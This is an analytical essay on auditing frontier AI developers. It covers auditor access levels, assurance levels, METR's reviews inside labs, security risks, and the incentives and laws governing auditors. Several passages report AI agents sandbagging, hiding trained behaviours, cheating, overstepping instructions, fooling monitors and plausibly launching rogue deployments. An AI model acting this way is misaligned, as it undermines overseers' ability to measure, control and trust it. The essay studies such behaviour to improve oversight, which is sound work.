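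Under the rules Longpre and colleagues propose, the outcome would depend on whether the program covered that software, what Cathedral did after it first saw confidential data, and whether it reported everything. "An absolute minimum" could mean one salary record or a thousand. An independent reviewer could check how much the agents accessed by comparing their logs with Anthropic's monitoring records. If the agents kept opening private files after the first one had proved the flaw, Anthropic's complaint would be justified, even though Anthropic needed to know about the flaw.

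## How much access an auditor needs

A tester with an ordinary account can show that the invoice agent has a flaw. An auditor often has the harder job of deciding whether to believe a developer who says it has none. How well an auditor can do this depends heavily on what the developer lets them see.

### One question at five levels of access

Suppose the model behind the invoice agent favors one supplier and has learned to deny it. An auditor wants to find out whether the model favors any supplier and, if so, which one.

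With black-box access, the auditor sees only the model's outputs. They can send it pairs of invoices that differ only in the supplier's name and compare the decisions. This works only if they happen to try the favored supplier's name, and a slight preference takes many invoices to detect. If the model approves 90% of doubtful invoices from most suppliers and 97% from the one it favors, the auditor needs about 190 invoices from each of two suppliers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

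Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. If the model answers "approve" or "reject" immediately, the auditor can read the 90% and the 97% directly, with one query for each supplier. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning might mention the supplier. Experts disagree about whether reading it counts as black-box access.

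White-box access covers the weights and the activity inside the model as it runs. The auditor could train a probe, a small program that reads this activity, to detect when the model treats a supplier as special. They could also calculate which changes to an invoice would most affect the decision, and use the results to search for the name instead of guessing.

An auditor who is allowed to retrain the model can also train a copy of it on a few examples of honest decisions. If the copy then treats one supplier very differently than the original did, the original may have had a hidden bias involving that supplier.

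Finally, the auditor could ask for documents and talk to staff. The training data might contain thousands of invoices from one supplier, all approved, and an engineer might remember who added them. An afternoon of this could settle a question that months of testing would not, unless the documents are incomplete or the engineer lies.

### The case against testing outputs alone

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had mostly black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that this access was too limited to justify how much governments were starting to rely on audits.

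Their main argument is that an auditor can show that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but cannot show that none exists, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. The auditor has to choose the inputs that seem relevant, and will miss failures that nobody thought of. A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

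Black-box auditors can't study the parts of a system separately either. If the agent rejects a forged invoice, they can't tell whether the model recognized the forgery or a filter blocked it. Asking the model isn't a reliable way to find out, because models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy to show what white-box access adds. An auditor might worry that a chatbot adjusts its answers to a user's politics. Reading many conversations could reveal examples, but finding none would prove little. If a classifier could not tell from the model's internal activity whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adjust its answers. It would not be proof, since the classifier might be a bad one.

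The right to retrain a model matters because safety training can hide a dangerous ability without removing it. Training on a few harmful examples can undo most of a model's safeguards, and anyone who stole the weights could do the same. The paper also stresses "outside-the-box" access, which covers the code, training data, internal test results and other records of how the developer built the system. It concludes that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that people who want more scrutiny should give auditors more access.

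### What later experiments found

The strongest support for giving auditors access to a model's internals comes from tests of bias. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that changes a concept inside the model and measures how the model's decisions change. The method often found substantial bias where ordinary black-box tests showed little, and a different black-box test confirmed that the bias was real.

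A game organized by the UK AISI gives more mixed support. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. One team prepared five models, two of which would underperform on certain tests unless they received a password. The other team had to identify which ones. After 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and probes, it had classified only one model correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagging the three that weren't.

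The black-box methods failed because the first team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model. Probes did better, but harmless quirks, such as a habit of using double negatives, caused false alarms. Retraining worked best, and a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so the auditors still got only two of the five right. Auditors who only want to know how capable a model is could still retrain it and measure the result, without deciding whether it had been sandbagging.

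A larger experiment weakens the case for white-box tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator then had ten guesses to identify each model's behavior. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which was black-box. With this tool, a second model wrote many varied openings for a text, and the investigator looked at how the target model continued them.

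White-box tools helped with the easiest group of models, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. But one white-box tool, which tried to push the models toward honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help, because the investigator used the tool too little, couldn't separate the signal from the noise, or drew no useful conclusion from the evidence.

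This result shows that access to weights is of limited value to an auditor who can't interpret what is inside them. It doesn't show that customers' access is enough, because several of the black-box tools, including the best one, need control over the raw text that goes into the model, which ordinary chat products don't offer. The investigator was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and had no tools for retraining.

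*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that black-box tests show how the system behaves, whereas a document or a probe may mislead. Even an auditor with excellent documents should therefore test the system directly, for example by sending forged invoices to an agent that processes them.

### Information and time

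An auditor needs information and time as well as access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these as three separate things that a developer can grant or withhold. An auditor who has the full weights for three days may learn less than one who has a good interface for two months.

Evaluators often have little time with a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues consider an evaluation long if it lasts more than 20 working days. Extra time lets evaluators fix broken tests and design new ones, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers.

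The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to fill the gap. Black-box access with minimal information could suit a minor update, and grey-box access with substantial information could suit a large jump in ability. White-box access with comprehensive information would be for cases such as when a release decision depends on the evaluation's result.

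The information an auditor gets can be as simple as a developer's answers to a list of questions. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, access to the model's reasoning helped it judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The checklist took little effort, but its value depended on OpenAI answering truthfully.

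### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based mainly on how much an auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor still has to assume | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; visible reasoning; a few internal documents | The company's statements are true | $300,000–$600,000 |
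| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access; samples of logs; records of decisions; interviews across the company | The company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and the samples are typical | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; the right to examine anything of concern | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
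| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus inspections of hardware and unannounced visits | Nobody has compromised the hardware supply or invented a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer gives the auditor a list of 200 internal tests and has misreported ten of the results. An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the list. An AAL-2 auditor might repeat 20 of the tests, chosen at random, which gives about a 66% chance of including at least one of the ten. But if the developer had left those ten tests off the list, repeating the others would never reveal them. An AAL-3 auditor would have a good chance of finding them because they could search the developer's systems directly. AAL-4 is for cases where a company or country might put great effort into cheating, such as an arms-control treaty on AI.

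Higher levels also protect against an honest mistake, where an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. A developer's public model may behave well while a riskier one runs internally. The invoice firm could loosen its filter a week after the audit. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and a company can protect its product while leaving its weights on a poorly guarded server. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as well as the model.

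"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the baseline for all frontier AI because it is feasible now. The paper calls AAL-1 the peak of current practice, and some developers have already taken part in pilots. The level has obvious limits and wouldn't meet some other industries' standards for an audit, but it is still better than a company's assessment of itself.

Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which could mean, for example, companies that had produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best. Auditors at this level draw conclusions mainly from evidence they have gathered themselves, and they check that the model they tested is the one on sale. They can catch careless work and selective reporting, which are more likely than elaborate fraud. Brundage and colleagues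 expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026, but thought that even with substantial investment, AAL-3 might not be feasible until early 2027 and AAL-4 until late 2027.

The cost estimates are very uncertain, as the paper acknowledges. But $1 million would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer in US state law. The price of AAL-2 is a weak reason to refuse it. Finding enough people able to do the work is a more serious difficulty.

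### METR inside four companies

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the best example so far of an outside group examining several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used those models. METR did the work in February and March.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it was plausible that agents working inside these companies could have launched a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) and had a motive to do so. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about the findings, says this had not been true six months earlier. METR documented 44 incidents, including cases of agents cheating and overstepping their instructions.

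The figure shows that such behavior happens, but without the number of tasks the agents performed it can't show how often.

METR also placed a tester, David Rein, inside Anthropic. He found that agents had very broad permissions, that some cloud computing jobs ran outside the monitoring, and that the monitors were easy to fool. But according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), models were "comically bad" at key parts of a rogue deployment and so couldn't do meaningful damage yet. Any reassurance from this was short-lived. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although this happened during a hacking test with filters switched off, not in ordinary internal work.

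An outsider testing the public products would have been unlikely to find any of this. Like an AAL-2 audit, the exercise examined internal use across a company, but it was short for that level and wasn't required to account for the possibility that the companies were lying.

The arrangement left some of the evidence private. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, describes confidential reports for each company alongside the public one. A company could learn about a specific weakness without revealing it to attackers, but the public had to rely on METR to include the important points in the public report.

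Two reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments show how an auditor can handle confidential information. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and discussed the redactions in the public version. METR found the evidence generally clear.

The other review was more critical. METR (2026) judged that the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey of how people at the company used its model. METR considered the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the answers likely to be poorly calibrated. An auditor can find and report faults like these without access to the model's weights, as long as it has the documents and is free to publish.

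METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) marks where private evidence influenced its conclusions. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on particular redactions, and METR did not judge whether the company was right to withhold the underlying tests and survey. Other agreements could ask the auditor to make that judgment, since an auditor who has seen the private material is the only outsider who can.

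METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round of assessments between August and October 2026. METR has also published a review of how OpenAI monitors the agents it uses internally.

### Theft, leaks and trade secrets

Developers object that every auditor they admit is one more person who could leak their secrets. The most detailed treatment of this problem is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. It identifies seven security risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of how the developer built it, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login credentials, and access that stays open after the work is finished.

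Their Access–Risk Matrix rates each kind of access against these risks and against the possible use of a model as a weapon. Part of it looks like this:

| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassed safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading weights and internal activity | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
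| Changing the model | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

Even black-box access carries some risk, since someone can use a model's answers to train a copy of it. Changing the model is the most dangerous kind of access overall, but retraining was also the most effective method in the sandbagging game. A sensible compromise is to let auditors retrain a separate copy on the developer's computers and delete it afterwards, so that their changes can't reach customers.

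The ratings are judgments from three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not measured frequencies. Some of the experts came from AI companies, and Google supported the project. Most of the examples involve hackers, contractors or employees instead of auditors. The closest precedent is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared in full on a file-sharing network soon after Meta gave it to approved researchers in 2023. But Meta had let the weights leave its computers, which an audit doesn't require.

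The most familiar solution is a secure room at the developer's offices, where auditors work on computers that can't send anything out. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 experts from about 80 countries. But the developer might watch the tests and train its next model to pass them, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that protect the auditor's secrets as well as the developer's.

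A cheaper option is remote access, in which the developer runs the auditor's program on the model and returns only the results. This lets the auditor use many white-box methods without holding the weights. Auditors could first try their programs on a mock model. Deciding which results are safe to return is the hard part, because enough of them could reveal the model's size or let someone reconstruct part of it. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, could keep the model secret from the auditor and the tests secret from the developer. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

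Developers can also vet auditors, make them sign confidentiality agreements and give each person access only to what their task requires. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to hire them. That is a fair point about trade secrets, but an auditor who works for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge between them.

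Hurel and colleagues found that stolen credentials and lingering access made other risks worse at every level. Suppose 20 auditors each have a 1% chance per month of having their login details stolen. If their access expires after a month, the chance of at least one theft is about 18%. If the accounts stay open for a year, it rises to about 91%. Automatic expiry takes little effort, so a developer that refuses an audit on security grounds should at least be able to explain why such measures aren't enough.

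The objection is a weak argument against letting an auditor read decision records in a locked room, but a stronger one against AAL-3, which would give outsiders white-box access to every model for years.

### Which developers are systemically important?

Deep audits are expensive and qualified auditors are scarce, so someone has to decide where these audits matter most. Bank regulation is one model for this. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began to identify banks whose failure could damage the whole economy. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, scores large banks on their size, complexity, cross-border business, links to other firms and how hard they would be to replace. The banks with the highest scores must hold extra capital and face closer supervision.

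A few AI models could be in a similar position. If thousands of businesses build agents on one model, a single fault could affect all of them on the same day. Regulators could use several methods to choose which models or developers to treat as systemically important.

| Test | Advantage | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training starts, and laws already use it | Capable models that were cheap to train |
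| Revenue | Easy to check in company accounts | A laboratory that keeps its best model for itself |
| Number of users | Measures how many people a fault could reach | Agents that do critical work for a few businesses |
| Dependence of other services | Measures the disruption if a model fails | A dangerous model that no outsider uses |
| Internal use | Covers the activity in which METR found its 44 incidents | Harm from widely used products |

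Dependence is the closest match to the banking idea and the hardest to measure in advance. Anthropic's 19-day suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 offers a rare chance to measure it. A regulator could ask the model's customers which services stopped, how quickly they switched to another model, and whether the replacement worked.

The analogy with banks fails in an important way. A bank does most of its systemic damage by collapsing, but an AI model could do its worst damage while working as well as its maker hoped. Extra capital can absorb a bank's losses, but it would not recover a stolen model or stop an escaped agent. A bank's importance also tends to change slowly, while a developer can replace its best model within months.

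The banking method of averaging several scores would be risky for the same reason. Suppose a secretive laboratory scores 100 out of 100 on both compute and internal use but zero on revenue, users and dependence, for an average of 40. A company with an older, weaker model and a huge number of customers might score 10 on each of the first two measures and 90 on each of the other three, for an average of 58. Auditors who went by the average would start with the second company, even if the laboratory's agents were far more likely to escape. A safer rule would require a deep audit after a high score on either dependence or internal use.

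Any fixed threshold will also miss some cases. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, below the $250 billion at which stricter US rules generally applied. When it failed in March 2023, federal authorities invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect all its depositors. An AI regulator would similarly need the power to apply its rules to a developer that fell below every threshold.

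Internal use is also a problem, because outsiders can't measure it without the access that the designation is meant to provide. A baseline audit of every frontier developer could solve this. An AAL-1 auditor would ask how many agents the company runs internally, what permissions they have and who monitors them. Worrying answers would lead to an AAL-2 audit.

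## Who audits frontier developers, who pays, and who checks the auditors

A developer that agrees to an audit usually chooses the auditor. If the developer also pays, the auditor has a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose an audit firm charges the maker of the invoice agent $1 million a year and hopes to keep the work for ten years. The firm could lose the contract and $9 million in future fees if its first report is harsh, but a lenient report costs it nothing unless somebody finds out.

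Most auditors may well be honest, but a developer that can choose its auditor only needs to find one that would overlook a serious fault, even if nine out of ten would report it. Over time, the lenient firm takes clients from the strict ones.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and plants paid about 24,000 ($480) on average, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

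Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old rules, and the other got four changes over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
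- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

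The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations under the new one. Because the same firms reported more truthfully under the new incentives, a shortage of competent auditors can't explain the false reports.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. This result is less certain than the one about reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the other group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for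 them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomized its timing.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat trial suggests that certificates and term limits are weak protection if the company still chooses and pays the auditor. An AI regulator could copy the central fund fairly easily. Illinois already plans to charge large frontier developers fees to pay for running its AI law, and a similar fee could fund audits.

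Back-checks would be harder to copy. Two teams can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, and a large difference suggests that one of them got it wrong. By contrast, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled method exists for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. If two auditors disagree about that, a third opinion may not show which was right. A second team could still check narrower facts, such as whether the developer ran a test, which version of the model it used and what score it got.

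Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. If a regulator had a 20% chance of rechecking each developer's audit in any year, a developer would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of going three years without a recheck. Rechecking a fifth of the findings in every audit would suit such a small industry better. Choosing auditors purely at random could also give a developer one that lacks the right skills or is working for its closest rival, so a regulator would have to draw from a short list of suitable firms.

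Gujarat's regulator also had the power to act on what it learned. In the year before the trial, it had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the plants. An accurate audit of an AI company will change much less if nobody can impose a penalty or delay a release because of it.

### Illinois from 2028

Illinois will be the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. SB 315 passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Annual audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

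Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, set out what happens:

1. The developer hires an independent third party with demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
2. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, following "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".
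3. The auditor's report states whether the company has substantially complied, explains each deviation and recommends improvements.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.
5. The developer keeps the report for the life of the model plus five years.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. An auditor therefore can't own the developer's shares, but it can still want to be rehired the next year, an incentive the Gujarat trial removed.

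A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as one that fails to report an incident, starting at up to $1 million. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a thorough audit could cost at least that much, so the threat of a public lawsuit is again probably the stronger deterrent.

Even a cooperative company has reasons to keep its audit report bland. Cooley, a law firm, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises developers to consider the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications between a company and its lawyers out of court. If lawyers decide what the auditor puts in writing, the public and the state might never see the most useful findings.

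### Keeping a promise and being safe

Law firms describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. Crowell & Moring writes that auditors will examine "model risks and mitigations", which sounds like a judgment about safety. Wilson Sonsini describes an audit of compliance with the law's requirements for a frontier AI framework, the document in which a developer explains how it manages catastrophic risks. Wilson Sonsini's narrower reading fits the wording better, since DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance".

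The safer of two products can fail a compliance audit while the other passes, because developers write their own frameworks and set their own risk thresholds. Suppose a firm promises never to sell an invoice-processing agent that pays more than 5% of forged invoices. It sells one that pays 4% and passes the audit. A competitor sets its limit at 1%, sells an agent that pays 2%, and fails, even though its agent pays half as many forgeries.

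Such audits could therefore encourage developers to promise less. A company that expects to miss a threshold can rewrite it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law puts some outside pressure on a framework's content by requiring it to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. That pressure will be weak if the standards are vague.

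Auditing whether a company follows its own framework is worthwhile because outsiders currently can't tell. An auditor could discover that the company skipped a promised test or ran it on an older model. Critics worry that the public will read "substantially complied" as "safe", so the audit should be described honestly. The published summary could state at the top whether the auditor judged the thresholds or only compliance with them. If the auditor didn't judge the thresholds, someone else still has to.

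### Licensed verifiers and outside tests

Several other designs give governments or outside testers a larger role. One relies on independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers. The draft Great American AI Act, a federal bill, includes this approach, and lawmakers in Virginia have also pursued it. In principle, officials set the goals and can revoke a license, while specialists choose the technical methods and update them faster than a legislature could.

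Licensing could keep out incompetent auditors, but Gujarat's auditors already had government certificates that the regulator could revoke. If developers can choose among licensed auditors, the auditors will compete for clients, possibly by being lenient. The licensing agency would need to recheck some of their work, or it may never learn which licenses to revoke.

The EU's code of practice addresses the safety of the model more directly than Illinois does. Developers that sign it agree to test models with systemic risk themselves and to have qualified outside evaluators test them too. They can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic, but it means a shortage of evaluators can leave a new model without any outside test. Developers also still choose their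 evaluators.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier developer let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company permanently, with access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

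Anthropic began doing this voluntarily. It announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had received such access and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

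Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges contrasts METR, whose access Anthropic can end whenever it likes, with bank supervisors, who work for the government and have legal powers. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.

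The charge of financial dependence is weaker. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models, including $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face inquiry. Gyges also suspects that money from Anthropic's investors reached METR through other organizations, but admits having no proof that anyone intended one of the main grants to end up there.

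METR's first results from this arrangement show its value and its limits. Anthropic's August risk report had concluded that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees, but adds that those models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator afraid of its host would probably have left that out. But METR published the review on November 5, 16 weeks after July 15, which is slow for a threshold meant to give early warning.

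The public also has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. That list is good practice because it shows readers where the gaps are. But readers can't judge whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

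In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further and outlined a law with five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. A legal duty would answer Gyges's objection that a company can throw its evaluators out. But it would not settle who selects the evaluators or what they may publish, and a developer that controlled both could still influence the result.

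### Who would do the work

METR's *Updates* page reports that the group raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so staffing is a more urgent problem than money. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, citing what METR has told the press. If METR placed six people inside each of five developers, it would have about five left for research, investigations and its other work. It can hire, but the developers also want to employ the people who know how to assess a frontier model.

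Other groups, such as Apollo Research and SecureBio, have narrower specialties. Accenture is much larger than any of them, but it sells services that help businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so its independence needs at least as much scrutiny as METR's. A developer might need several evaluators for one audit, plus a firm that knows how to check records and internal controls.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is trying to build a profession of frontier AI auditors. It is a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, who previously worked on policy at OpenAI, and it published the four AI Assurance Levels. AVERI promotes audits and develops methods for them but doesn't compete for audit work, so it has less reason to please developers. When it launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million.

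The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations that includes METR, has published its first common standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. This could help an evaluator refuse bad terms, such as a developer's demand to approve the conclusions, because the evaluator can point to a rule that its competitors also follow. But the standard covers only how evaluators work and doesn't set a level of safety that models have to meet.

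The Illinois law calls for auditors to follow generally accepted standards, which is a serious problem because AI auditing has few. An AI auditor could borrow financial auditors' long-established rules for sampling records and documenting findings, but no comparable rules establish which tests are enough to show that a model won't deceive its developer.

Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make structured, standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Good scores on alignment tests may also mean only that training taught a model to do well on those tests. Cotra would make the evidence about risk more transparent so that researchers can develop standards from it. The redactions in METR's November assessment make this harder because they hide some of the evidence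 from outside researchers.

Waiting for complete standards would be a mistake, though, because auditors can already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and fixed the faults it found. They would also find which claims are too vague to check, and regulators could then require developers to state them more precisely.

### Capture and cost

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry gaining control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Karpf (2026) is also distrustful in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay. He supports regulation but questions whether the AI industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

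This objection applies more to speed limits than to audits, because a limit on progress could preserve the leader's advantage, while an audit mainly gives the leader more to explain. Companies can still influence how demanding an audit is. The Daily Herald reports that Illinois lawmakers amended SB 315 to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a group called Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. The changes clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. These are reasonable things to clarify, and the article doesn't show that the changes weakened the law, but a company hoping for an easy audit would want to influence the same provisions.

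If every developer had to be audited, the cost could favor large companies. Even the cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimates costs $300,000, which is 1.5% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 million. Illinois avoids this problem by requiring audits only of large frontier developers, but a well-funded startup with little revenue could then train a frontier model without having to be audited. A central fund could close that gap by charging developers according to their revenue and paying for everyone's audits.

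### Checking the auditors

American accounting offers a model for supervising auditors. In 2002, Congress put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit oversight body that decides who may perform audits, investigates auditors and can fine them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Forced rotation would be hard in AI for now because there are so few qualified evaluators that a developer might not find a good replacement.

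An AI oversight body could start smaller, by keeping a list of approved auditors, reading their unredacted reports, and having a second team repeat some of the work. It could also require auditors to disclose their funding, free computing, former employers, and close personal ties to the company. Readers could then judge Gyges's complaints from a public record instead of guessing where a grant came from.

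The same body would need to inspect auditors' security, since a group that works inside several developers holds secrets from all of them. METR voluntarily disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and attackers later probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case. An oversight body could make such disclosure a condition of being allowed to audit.
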